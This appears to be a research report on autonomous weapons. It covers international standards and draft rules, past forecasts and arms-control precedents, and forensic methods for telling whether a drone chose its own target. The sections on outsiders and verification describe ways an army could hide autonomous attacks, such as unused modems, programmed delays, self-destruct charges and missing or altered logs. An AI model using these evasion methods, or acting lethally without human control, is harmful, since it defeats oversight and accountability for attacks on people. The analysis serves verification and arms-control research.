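| A supervised ship's gun shoots down missiles | Allowed, and exempt from senior review | Allowed |
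| A drone attacks any tank in an empty square for 20 minutes | Allowed after senior review or a waiver | Allowed if the user can anticipate and limit the effects |
| A drone attacks any bus on a road that soldiers use | Allowed after senior review or a waiver, if the commander judges it lawful | Forbidden, because a bus is not military by nature |
| A drone attacks any soldier in the square | Allowed after senior review or a waiver, if the commander judges it lawful | Forbidden |
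| An officer approves a name from a list after 20 seconds | Outside the Directive, because the software is not a weapon | Outside the proposal, because a person chose the target |

The United States and the Red Cross disagree most about autonomous drones that would attack people. The American standard lets a commander decide case by case whether to use them. The Red Cross wants to ban them for every army, because it doesn't trust commanders in a hard-fought war to make that decision.

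Neither standard does much to prevent hasty approval of targets that software proposes, although this is how AI already influences most attacks. The Lieber Institute cites the 20-second checks in Gaza as evidence that flexible judgment can become a rubber stamp. The warning is fair, but a stricter rule for autonomous weapons would not have applied to Lavender either, since officers approved each strike and ordinary aircraft carried it out.

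According to the same article, the American standard requires that commanders and operators be able to override a weapon when necessary. This is hard to reconcile with the Directive, in which weapons that an operator can override are only one kind of autonomous weapon. A drone without a radio link could pass the senior review if officials were satisfied with the judgment behind its launch.

The experts' September report uses both "control" and "human judgment", so each side can cite the term it prefers. Turkey stated for the record that these terms create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. The December 2025 draft was more concrete and suggested limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks for a weapon acting by itself. It also suggested ensuring that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it disables itself.

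Such limits are also easier to check than a commander's good faith. Investigators might establish from wreckage and flight records that a drone searched for two hours when the rules allowed 20 minutes. To judge whether a commander honestly believed that a square was empty, they would need evidence of what the commander knew, which is in the army's own files.

### What the drafts say about verification

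Under the December draft, states were to review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents through "effective internal mechanisms". The draft included no inspections, no duty to declare weapons to other states and no international body to receive complaints. It encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges would work in much the same way. Such exchanges could show how a government says it controls its weapons, but not how a crew controlled a particular weapon on a given day.

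According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft included requirements for the traceability and explainability of these weapons. Traceability means someone can reconstruct afterwards what the software did and who gave which orders. The military would still have held the records, but an outside investigator could have asked for them. The September cuts removed these requirements, so a state could follow the whole report and have no such records.

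When France welcomed the final report in September, it listed "verification measures" among the contents. It didn't explain the term, which most likely refers to states' legal reviews of their own weapons. Before the adoption, Turkey stated that nothing in the report should require a country to share source code or training data. Nobody else spoke when the chair asked for further comments.

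## What do past forecasts and precedents suggest about 2050?

If the Geneva experts finish their draft on time, in 2028, 2050 will still be 22 years away. Militaries have published forecasts for 22 years or more ahead, and some are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Seventeen years of military forecasts

The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) describes a final phase, from 2025 to 2047, in which drones would engage targets automatically, swarm, and refuel in the air by themselves. People would increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". The plan required political and military leaders to settle when lethal decisions by machines were appropriate and who was responsible for mistakes before machines made such decisions, and to start "in the near term". The Pentagon adopted an approval procedure for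 autonomous weapons in 2012, but governments still disagree about both questions.

The schedule for new aircraft failed sooner. The US Air Force wanted a medium-sized drone by 2020 whose later versions would take over most missions, including air combat. It cancelled the planned successor to its Reaper drone in 2012. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental uncrewed jet meant to accompany fighters, first flew in 2019, and the prototypes for the Air Force's later Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme followed only in 2025. The Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced the plan after less than five years. A plan is a weak forecast because it fails without funding, even if the technology would have worked.

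British forecasters came closer. On 30 June 2014, the Ministry of Defence launched a report on trends to 2045, according to the Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014). According to TechRepublic's *The robots are coming* (2014), the report considered global agreement on military unmanned systems unlikely, which has been right so far. It also said some experts expected robots to begin replacing infantry in some developed countries' armies within ten years. The Ukrainian assault near Lyptsi, which used machines and no infantry, came ten and a half years later. The experts were roughly right about robots, but people steered those machines remotely, so the assault was not evidence of autonomy.

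Other predictions are too vague to score. In November 2020 the head of Britain's armed forces, General Sir Nick Carter, suspected that the country could have an army of 120,000 "in the near future", of which "30,000 might be robots", according to the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The UK's Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021). Whether any army has reached that number depends on whether disposable drones count as robots. Ukraine built more than 30,000 of them a week in 2024, but no army has anything close to 30,000 robots that can do a soldier's whole job.

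In a March 2015 exercise sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory, 29 participants imagined falling asleep and waking in the middle of a battle in 2050. *Visualizing the Tactical Ground Battlefield in the Year 2050* (Kott, Alberts and colleagues, 2015) reported that they expected swarms of robots, few humans, and a pace of fighting that would move people from in the loop to on the loop "in many instances". The paper defined "on the loop" unusually, as being able to act only "after the fact or in anticipation of expected behaviors". Someone in that position can't stop an attack in time, so by the definitions used here they would be out of the loop.

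Part of that battlefield arrived within ten years. The organisers had asked whether those sensors and smart munitions might bring "a new era of trench warfare", and they helped to do so in Ukraine. Participants also expected defensive force fields and soldiers with implanted enhancements, neither of which is near. To keep the discussion manageable, they left out policy, budgets and geopolitics, so their forecasts of what robots might do in 2050 are little guide to what governments would allow.

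The UK Ministry of Defence's expectations about whether AI will be allowed to act without a human have changed. *Future Operating Environment 2035* (2015) said Western militaries would probably insist that humans make the decision to engage targets, while some adversaries might not. The 2018 edition of the ministry's trends report, quoted by The Independent, still expected humans to be "central to the decision-making process". *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) describes a move to "human-starting-the-loop", and in some circumstances to no human in the loop, if AI "verifiably outperforms humans".

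That is a large change in eleven years, though the later document is neither official policy nor a definitive forecast. Its condition is also hard to meet, because an army would have to prove that software chooses targets better than people do, and nobody has published field data showing this.

### Eighteen months in Ukraine

Forecasts from the war in Ukraine cover much shorter periods. A developer who makes drones for Ukraine's National Guard said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, apparently written in early 2026, that both sides already had autonomous weapons but did not use them widely. He expected "increasing adoption within the next 18 months", or by about autumn 2027.

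A rise from ten such drones to 20 would satisfy this forecast, though it is sometimes remembered as predicting widespread use, so it has probably come true already. Since the spring, Ukrainian officials have described Russian drones that picked their own aim points in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukraine has tested systems that select targets in Crimea. But use has not become widespread. Ukrainian soldiers said in October that people still made the decision to attack.

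In the same article, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. A few months later, Kokhanovskyy described the alleged 2024 test of a "Terminator mode". Nobody can properly score a forecast of an event if insiders can't agree on whether it has already happened.

Developers may also be too optimistic about their software. The founder of the German company Lancelot Systems expected the next version of its software to match the best drone pilots, and showed a reporter vehicles that the software had labelled with 80 or 90 percent certainty. These scores are the program's own estimates, and a badly trained program can give high scores to wrong labels. A Ukrainian officer told the same outlet that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots had spotted.

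Forecasters have generally been better at predicting what machines would be able to do than when armies would let them do it. In July 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter correctly predicting that weapons that select targets by themselves were feasible "within years, not decades". Since 2009, American planners have described the move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop as the next step. The Air Force's plan for small drones from 2016 to 2036 put one pilot in charge of a whole fleet but still left the decision on airstrikes to a human, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*.

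### Why 2050 is too far away to predict

In 2002, 24 years ago, the United States had just begun firing missiles from Predator drones. The year 2050 is equally far ahead, and AI has changed more abruptly than aircraft have.

Air Force planners wrote in 2009 that target-recognition software usually compared sensor data with stored templates. In 2012 a neural network misclassified 15 percent of the images in an international image-recognition contest, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Engineers soon abandoned most older methods. Even an expert on drones could have failed to foresee this in 2009, because the advance came from outside the military.

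Expert forecasts have also shifted suddenly. In 2022, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. When Katja Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023, the date had moved to 2047. A forecast that moves 13 years in one year can't support a precise prediction for 2050. The question also covered only what machines could do, so we couldn't infer from even a perfect answer whether a general would trust one with a weapon.

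Small differences in the rate of progress add up over such a long time. Take the earlier example of an area with 20 fighters and 980 civilians, in which software finds 19 fighters and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilians. Suppose engineers halve that error rate at regular intervals until 2050:

| Halving time | Improvement over 24 years | Civilians flagged | Share of targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
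| No progress | None | About 20 | About half |
| Six years | 16 times | About 1.2 | About 6% |
| Two years | 4,096 times | About 0.005 | About 1 in 4,000 |

No one knows which row is closest. Enemies will also use decoys and disguises, so progress on test images may not carry over to the battlefield.

Some conclusions hold even if AI stops improving. Armies could still shoot down missiles without human approval and send drones to attack radars, as they already do. The hardware is already cheap and would keep spreading. In 2015 the UK Ministry of Defence expected armed groups and developing states to gain access to capable systems, which wouldn't require a scientific breakthrough. An army could also change its orders to let existing drones attack without human confirmation, even if the drones did it badly.

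Slower progress in AI would matter most where software has to judge a situation, such as on a crowded street or when planning a campaign. People might keep making those decisions for decades simply because machines remained worse at them.

### Promises that held and promises that broke

Precedents show what makes military restraint last, though they can't replace a forecast for 2050. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons were common. The ban is a protocol to the CCW, the same forum that now discusses autonomous weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. The protocol has no inspectors. It has held mainly because the weapon had little military value, since an army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot the soldier. The ban's limits were also clear, and they left range-finders and other useful lasers legal.

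The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines also has a clear boundary. It covers mines set off by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", words the Red Cross wants to apply to autonomous weapons. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. After Russia invaded Ukraine, mines looked much more useful to Russia's neighbours, and five of them (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. A country at war cannot leave until the war ends, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, a step for which the treaty has no procedure.

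The record on chemical weapons is mixed. An 1899 declaration banned projectiles made to spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and argued that it had not broken the declaration. A 1925 protocol banned any use in war. In the Second World War both sides in Europe had large stocks but did not use them on the battlefield, partly because their troops had gas masks and each side could retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China and Iraq later used it against Iran and the Kurds, mostly against people with little protection or means to retaliate. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention added inspectors, who could visit factories and count shells. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and, according to international investigators, used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

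Submarine warfare is the most worrying precedent. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before bringing the people aboard to safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. The rule was clear, and breaches were hard to hide. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its protection and might face a hidden gun. Germany abandoned the rule in stages after 1939. The United States, which had long defended the freedom of the seas, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. At Nuremberg the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rule, but they did not base his sentence on those violations, because Britain and the United States had fought in a similar way.

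The rules on bombing cities were also much less clear. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany agreed to President Roosevelt's request not to bomb civilians. Within a year Britain and Germany were bombing each other's capitals. Both governments could say they were aiming at military targets, but a British review in 1941 found that only a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. An air force that could not hit a factory at night had to either give up attacking it or bomb the surrounding city.

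The table compares these cases with autonomous weapons. The ratings are judgements, and with so few cases they can't be turned into odds.

| Weapon or practice | Military value | Clear boundary? | Easy to check? | Public revulsion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Yes | No | Strong | Ban has held |
| Anti-personnel mines | Moderate, but high on a threatened border | Yes | Partly | Strong | Broad ban, recent withdrawals |
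| Chemical weapons | Low against protected troops | Yes, since 1925 | Yes, with inspectors | Strong | Mostly held, with serious breaches |
| Sinking merchant ships without warning | High | Yes | Yes | Strong at first | Rule collapsed |
| Bombing cities | High, as planners saw it | No | Raids yes, aims no | Strong | Promises collapsed |
| Autonomous attacks on equipment | High where links fail | No | No | Weak | Open |
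| Autonomous attacks on people | High on an emptied front, low in cities | Clearer | No | Stronger, but it varies | Open |

A weapon's military value is the best guide to whether past restrictions on it held or failed. The rule against submarines sinking merchant ships without warning failed even though its boundary was clear and compliance was easy to check, while the ban on blinding lasers has held without inspectors. By this measure, a ban on all autonomous weapons has poor prospects, because armies would have to give up weapons that already work against radars and missiles. The difference between a legal drone and an illegal one could also be a software setting.

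A ban on autonomous attacks on people is more promising, because it would leave the most useful weapons legal. It would resemble the mine treaty and share its weakness, which is that countries that fear invasion have the strongest reason to leave. The UK Ministry of Defence sees a possible trend of "withdrawalism" from treaties, and seems to consider new norms for novel technology unlikely by 2040.

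Public revulsion may not make up for this. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) reported considerable opposition to lethal autonomous systems in Britain and the United States, but opposition fell significantly when the question gave some context and wasn't framed as a matter of life or death. Voters who oppose autonomous weapons in general may accept a drone that defends their own border. But opposition could grow after a massacre, as opposition to gas did after the First World War.

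### What would make each level routine?

We call a form of delegation routine here if units can use it under standing orders, without special permission for each mission. Each of the five levels has different obstacles.

Stopping incoming munitions (level 1) is already routine on warships. For the small interceptors that now chase drones, armies need either sensors that reliably recognise friendly and civilian aircraft or airspace they can keep empty. They also have to be willing to let an interceptor attack unless someone objects.

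Specialised weapons such as the Harpy are well established for attacks on equipment in a bounded area (level 2). Routine use of cheap camera drones for such attacks would require software that works despite snow, smoke and decoys, and lawyers would have to be able to review updates as quickly as engineers write them. Commanders would also need a reason to prefer level 2 to terminal guidance, most likely long flights beyond radio contact.

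Attacks on people (level 3) require less technology than is often assumed if an army doesn't care whom it hits. Drones that attack anything moving could become routine on an emptied front as soon as commanders allowed them. An army that intends to obey the law faces much harder requirements. Its software would have to recognise wounded and surrendering soldiers, or the army would need a dependable way to know that none were there. The software would also have to stop mistaking the army's own troops for the enemy's.

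Running targeting across a campaign (level 4) would require a network that links most of an army's sensors and weapons and keeps working under attack. It would also require trust. The US Air Force expected to build that trust in small steps and to let commanders change how much autonomy a system has during a mission. The main difficulty is testing, because an army can try a drone's software on thousands of vehicles but fights few campaigns, and each enemy behaves differently. A government would also have to trust whoever controlled the network. According to TechRepublic, the British trends report of 2014 warned that one person could theoretically operate a robotic army.

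At level 5, "routine" would mean that a system able to start or widen a war, or launch nuclear weapons, was switched on all the time, even if it never acted. Building such a system may be easier than getting leaders to adopt it. In 2009 the US Air Force suggested that a nuclear strike by drones might be technically feasible before the safeguards were ready. Leaders would have to give up a power they have strong reasons to keep, most plausibly because they feared an attack would kill them before they could respond. They would also have to accept the risk that a false alarm could start a war for as long as the system was on. If that risk were 1 percent a year, a system switched on today would have about a 21 percent chance of starting a war by mistake before the end of 2050 (1 − 0.99²⁴).

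## What can outsiders learn about how a weapon was controlled?

A ban on autonomous attacks would be worth little if nobody could tell when a state had broken it. Witnesses could see a submarine sink a merchant ship without warning, and inspectors could count chemical shells, but when a drone hits a truck, the damage looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

### Why inspecting the weapon is not enough

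Autonomous weapons can be built without the kind of large plant that foreign governments can look for when a country enriches uranium for a bomb, which usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that autonomy is mainly in software and that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. An autonomous drone may differ from a piloted one in only one setting.

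A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz, inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists for a drone, which weighs the same and gives off the same heat whether or not its program waits for a pilot's command.

Inspectors could read the weapon's program if the army let them, but they would learn only how it was set up at the time. Suppose they visit a depot on Monday and confirm that all 1,000 drones there wait for an operator to choose a target. On Tuesday the army could load a different version, or a crew could change a setting just before launch. Neural networks are also hard to inspect, because experts have not agreed on a conclusive way to examine their internal workings.

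Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI to biological weapons, whose treaty still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Many governments and companies do the relevant research, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has civilian uses. The same is true of military AI, and software is easier to copy and hide than a laboratory.

Kallenborn therefore proposes to focus on how weapons are used instead of how they are produced. This includes *after-the-fact verification*, which means checking how an attack was controlled after it is over. It relies heavily on drone forensics, which *Sherlock Drone*, by Kallenborn and Plichta, describes as an important new method for security and law enforcement. This can't save the people an illegal attack has killed. Kallenborn expects it to deter only some violations, especially the worst, and only if other states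 punish the ones it uncovers.

### Why testimony is unreliable

The people who know how a weapon was controlled usually have an interest in what outsiders believe about it. Manufacturers tend to boast about their weapons' autonomy, the armies that use the weapons tend to deny it, and those armies' opponents tend to allege it.

The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised AI that helped the operators of its large Orion drone. Ukrainian specialists who examined Orions that had been shot down found no onboard computer of the kind AI typically needs, and Bondar concluded that the Orion was an ordinary piloted drone with limited automated assistance. The wrecks were good evidence against AI in the aircraft, but not against AI in the control station, which was not part of the wreckage.

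Another Russian company, ZALA Aero, said its Lancet drones had hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones. That would be impressive if software had steered the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. They may be right, though they also have a reason to play down a Russian weapon.

An army that uses autonomous weapons has reasons to deny it, including legal trouble and, in a case like Libya, an arms embargo. An army that doesn't use them would issue the same denial, so outsiders learn little from it. When Turkish officials said that a person ordered every Kargu-2 strike, outsiders could not prove them right or wrong.

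Accusations about a weapon's autonomy can go well beyond what its hardware shows. The Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov called a version of Russia's Shahed attack drone a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target by itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) describes a Shahed variant with the same Nvidia computer, which specialists recovered in June 2025. It had a camera and a video guidance system, and the computer could have been used for either terminal guidance or automatic target selection.

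Agreement between enemies is weaker evidence than usual when both sides can gain from the claim. In September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine and already had autonomous drones. *Такие технологии Россия применяет давно* (Скубей, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet RT, quoted experts who did not deny this and praised Russia's "outstanding results". The claim gives Russia a reputation for advanced weapons, and a Ukrainian official who warns of a gap may win money to close it.

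Beskrestnov is also the source of much of the public evidence about Russia's autonomous drones, so five news reports that quote him still count as one source. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) reports that after a Molniya drone with no control antenna attacked a Ukrainian site, he asked Ukrainians to report similar finds to him or to military commanders. That is sensible for defence, but it means that Ukraine, a party to the war, sees the evidence first.

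### What wreckage and components show

Armies buy cheap drones in huge numbers because they expect to lose them, so investigators have plenty of wreckage. Groups such as Conflict Armament Research already identify the parts in it and trace where they came from.

Examining a weapon's parts works very well for answering questions about trade. Bondar's study covers 705 AI-related components from Russian drones, more than half of them from companies based in the United States. Markings on an Nvidia module from a Russian S-71M cruise missile showed that it was made in March 2025, after the West had restricted such exports, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

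A weapon's parts reveal much less about who chose its target. A camera and an AI computer may be there only for navigation, as Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes of the V2U. Navigation by camera is older than modern AI, and American Tomahawk missiles matched images of the ground in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that drones using machine learning generally still needed an operator, for instance to identify a target.

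Missing parts can be more informative. Kallenborn argues that the absence of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. This is convincing for a drone that would have to recognise soldiers in video, but not for every autonomous weapon. The Harpy found radars by their signals long before such chips existed, and a program that attacks anything moving can run on modest hardware, as the home-made paintball turrets suggest.

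An army can keep outsiders from examining a weapon's parts by fitting a self-destruct charge. Labels can also mislead. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2025), an online archive of weapon photographs, shows a communications module from a Russian Gerbera drone. The module is labelled as an industrial modem for fixed sites, but Ukrainian military sources identified it as a more capable module that lets drones form a network. Even honest reports can disagree. Published accounts of the V2U give two model numbers for the circuit board that holds its AI computer, a discrepancy that an independent laboratory could easily settle.

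### What a missing receiver proves

The lack of any way to receive commands is much stronger evidence that a drone is autonomous than the presence of an AI chip. The V2U shows both the strength and limits of this evidence.

Early V2U drones had modems that let a pilot fly them by video over a Ukrainian phone network, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Later versions had no modem, and specialists had found at least three of them by the time Mezha published *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. But in February 2026, a V2U turned up with a Chinese mesh modem, which passes signals from drone to drone. Such a network can carry live control of the drone, according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*.

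An investigator therefore cannot tell from the drone's model name alone whether a pilot could have been in contact with it, and must examine each wreck. The new modem also does not prove that pilots are choosing targets again, since the drones might use it to exchange information with one another or to send back pictures of what they hit.

A receiver can be missing from a wreck for several reasons:

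- The crash destroyed it, or somebody removed it before investigators arrived.
- The pilot steered through a fibre-optic cable, in which case investigators may find the spool, or cable on the ground behind the drone.
- The drone was flying to coordinates that a person had entered before launch.
- A person had loaded a picture of one particular target, and the software was looking only for that.
- The software was choosing its own target.

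The investigators may also have looked for the wrong kind of receiver. TurDef's *Russia Deploys LTE-Controlled FPV Drones in Ukraine* describes small drones that a larger Molniya drone releases five to ten kilometres from the target, and that a distant pilot then controls through the mobile network. Their wrecks contained phone modules and SIM cards instead of an ordinary radio link. The phone company may also have a record of when the SIM card was connected and how much data it sent. A steady stream of data until impact would suggest somebody was watching.

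A missing receiver proves at most that nobody could steer the drone by radio or call it off. It doesn't prove that software chose the target, because a person may have done so before launch. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that Beskrestnov took the Molniya's lack of an antenna as a sign that it was both navigating and targeting without an operator. The missing antenna supports the claim about navigation much better than the claim about targeting.

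An army that wanted to hide autonomous attacks could leave a cheap modem in each drone and not use it. A modem in the wreckage is therefore weak evidence that a person was controlling the drone.

### What stored code and logs show

A drone's memory may hold its program, which shows what the drone could do, and a flight record, which can show what it did.

Ukrainian specialists have read several programs. They could read the software on the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia because the module was not encrypted. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that finds objects in images.

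Such software can also draw boxes around vehicles on a pilot's screen, or keep a drone pointed at a vehicle the pilot has already chosen. A drone may also carry code that it never uses. Software recovered from V2Us suggested that a courier version was still in development, but this is not evidence that those drones had delivered parcels.

The most revealing part of the drone's program is the code that runs after it recognises an object. If that code waits for an operator's command, a person was probably in the loop. If it starts a dive, the drone could attack without a command, though the crew may have switched that function off.

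A flight log could show whether a person selected the target. Suppose the log shows that the last command reached the drone at 14:02, that the software first detected a truck at 14:09, and that the drone dived at 14:10. An operator could not have selected that truck from the drone's video. Someone could still have selected it from another drone's video before 14:02, so investigators would also need to know what target image or description was stored on the drone.

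When experts recover a common commercial drone, they can often compare its software with a reference copy of the normal version. Kallenborn warns that they have no such copy for military drones, which may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. An army can also keep no log, or store it in memory that loses its contents when the power fails.

Unencrypted memory is easy to read but also easy to alter. Whoever holds the wreck could add a list of civilian targets after the crash. Independent experts would need to copy the memory soon after recovery, in front of witnesses, and compute a digital fingerprint that would expose later changes. These steps would not show what happened to the wreck before the experts arrived. The attacker's own records could fill such gaps, but only if the attacker could not edit them.

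### Can behaviour reveal an autonomous weapon?

Some evidence doesn't require a wreck. Kallenborn suggests that sensors could catch autonomous weapons reacting faster than people can.

A person takes about a quarter of a second just to respond to a flash of light, and longer to recognise a vehicle and decide to attack it. If a truck emerges from behind a barn and a drone turns towards it a tenth of a second later, the pilot can't have chosen to turn after seeing it emerge. But the pilot might have locked on to the truck before it went behind the barn, in which case the software was only finding it again.

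An army can hide how fast its drones react by programming a delay. A V2U cruises at about 60 kilometres an hour, so it flies 17 metres during a one-second delay, which hardly matters when it is hunting trucks. The same delay matters more for an interceptor chasing a drone that flies ten times as fast. Reaction speed is therefore more likely to reveal autonomy in the defensive weapons that few people object to than in a drone that hunts soldiers.

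Flight paths are also hard to interpret. On 14 July 2026 a drone, probably a Molniya, hit a moving Peugeot in the Kharkiv region and killed its 61-year-old driver. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road and killed man* took the precise hit as a sign that someone was piloting the drone in real time. That is plausible, but the hit could also have come from the Molniya's ordinary terminal guidance, which can follow a moving car once a pilot has locked on to it, or from a drone that had chosen the car itself.

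The number of strikes per operator can be more persuasive. Suppose 300 drones hit 300 separate moving vehicles within one minute, and the attacking unit has 20 operators. Each operator would have had four seconds per drone, enough to approve a strike but hardly enough to examine the target. If the targets were buildings, the same raid would be weak evidence, because the drones could have flown to preset coordinates. Kallenborn would therefore also look for drones that change their behaviour when something unexpected happens.

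Outsiders rarely know how many operators an army had available, especially if pilots can work from another city, so they can rarely show that there were too many drones for people to fly. With small groups, they can't show this at all. The seven V2Us that reportedly circled and attacked together in May 2025 could have had seven pilots. Beskrestnov, who reported the attack, said the drones recognised one another by colours painted on their wings, but pilots could use those colours too.

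Long War Journal adds that the drones could have communicated over the phone network or Wi-Fi. Bondar thinks they recognised one another by sight but acknowledges inferring this from images and the drones' behaviour. The drones reportedly attacked vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. Ukrainian troops often use civilian vehicles, so even if the software picked these targets, the attack doesn't show whether it mistook civilian vehicles for military ones or someone had told it to attack them.

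### Orders, doctrine and purchases

An intercepted order could show directly how a weapon was controlled. A commander's order to release ten drones in automatic mode over a certain square would be strong evidence of autonomous control. A recording of a pilot describing the target during the final dive would be equally strong evidence of human control.

Most intercepts would be less clear. The word "automatic" might refer to the autopilot, and an army that knows its enemy is listening can stage a conversation. Intelligence services also dislike publishing recordings, because the enemy then learns which channel to stop using. Outsiders then have to trust a summary, as they did with the UN panel's confidential sources on Libya. Intercepts would probably become rarer as autonomous attacks became routine, because crews acting under standing orders don't need a new order for each mission.

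Armies leave a longer paper trail when they adopt a weapon because, as Kallenborn notes, they must fit it into their doctrine, training and organisation. The Molfar investigation found that in 2023 a co-founder of the Russian drone maker Albatros told the defence ministry about talks with an AI team on guidance for small attack drones. It also found a Moscow researcher's name on patents for automatically recognising military equipment.

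These documents show that Russians wanted such software, but not that any drone used it in a particular attack or that the buyers wanted more than terminal guidance. Companies also patent things they never build. Training plans are ambiguous too. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, which suggests that it will still rely on people, but the plan covers civilian drones as well.

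A government can classify much of the information about how a weapon was controlled. The United States publishes its rules and budget requests for autonomous weapons, while far less is public about China's. Judging countries by their public documents could therefore make the more open one look further ahead than it is.

### How sure could an investigator be?

Weak clues can add up to a fairly strong case. Suppose investigators recover a drone with no receiver, find target-recognition code in its memory, and want to estimate the probability that it selected its own target. The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two clues are independent, meaning that once we know how the drone was controlled, finding one clue makes the other no more or less likely.

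Before examining the wreck, the investigators think there is a 10 percent chance that the drone was autonomous. Out of 1,000 such wrecks, 100 would be autonomous and 900 would not. Suppose the receiver is missing from 90 percent of the autonomous wrecks and 5 percent of the others. Then 90 autonomous wrecks and 45 others would lack a receiver, so finding no receiver in this wreck raises the chance that the drone was autonomous to 90 out of 135, or about 67 percent.

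The same calculation is quicker with odds. The initial odds that the drone was autonomous are 1 to 9. A missing receiver is 18 times as likely if the drone was autonomous (0.9 / 0.05), which changes the odds to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. If recognition code is twice as likely in an autonomous drone, finding it doubles the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent.

The result depends heavily on the inputs:

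| Assumptions | After the missing receiver | After the code as well |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 67% | 80% |
| Only 1% of such drones are autonomous | 15% | 27% |
| 30% of the other wrecks lack a receiver, because fibre-optic cables are common | 25% | 40% |
| All drones of this type carry recognition code | 67% | 67% |

The starting estimate should come from what investigators know about the type of drone. For an ordinary Molniya, which Russia launches by the thousand with a pilot choosing the target, 1 percent might be more reasonable than 10. For a V2U, the estimate should be much higher. The third row shows that a missing antenna becomes less informative as more pilots use fibre-optic cables, though investigators can rule out some of those cases if they find no spool.

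The two clues are probably not independent. If most piloted drones without receivers use cables and carry ordinary terminal-guidance software, finding the code adds almost no evidence. If most of the other drones without receivers fly to preset coordinates and do not need such code, finding it should raise the estimate above 80 percent.

Investigators also need to know how officials chose the wreck. If 5 percent of wrecks of non-autonomous drones lack a receiver, the chance of finding at least one such wreck among 50 is about 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Ukraine could therefore show journalists a drone without a receiver even if Russia had no autonomous drones. The journalists should ask how many other wrecks the officials examined and what they found.

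An estimated 80 percent chance that an accusation is correct would be a good reason to demand the attacker's records but a poor basis for sanctions, because about one such accusation in five would be wrong.

### Did anyone really judge the target?

These methods work best for determining whether a person could have chosen the target, and are far less useful when a decision-support system proposed the target and a person approved it.

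Before a Lancet strike, according to Bondar, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew and its software select a target. The station then sends the coordinates and some images to the Lancet. The wreck might still contain those images, but it would not show why the crew accepted the target or how long anyone looked at it. *Drone Forensics*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, advises investigators to analyse every part of a drone system, not only the aircraft. In this case the most important part is the ground station, which the attacker still has.

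A bomb or missile aimed with the help of a system like Maven reveals even less. Its fragments would be the same however long an officer had studied the target. An intercepted message saying "approved" would prove only that someone approved. A computer record might show that the file was open for ten minutes, but not whether the officer was studying it all that time.

Mistaken strikes sometimes reveal how well targets were reviewed. If a recent satellite image clearly shows a school and an army bombs it as a military site, the reviewers either never saw the image or failed to act on it. But this is evidence about only one of the thousands of targets on the list. Estimates of the average review time per target, like those for the Iran war, depend on the number of reviewers, which armies seldom publish. The alleged 20-second checks in Gaza became public because officers described them to a journalist.

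## Could a state prove that a person ordered each attack?

An army that flies a drone by remote control usually has the video, the commands and the operator's name, which is the evidence that investigators look for in the wreckage. It could show these records after an accusation, but outsiders would have little reason to trust files that the army had kept on its own computers for months.

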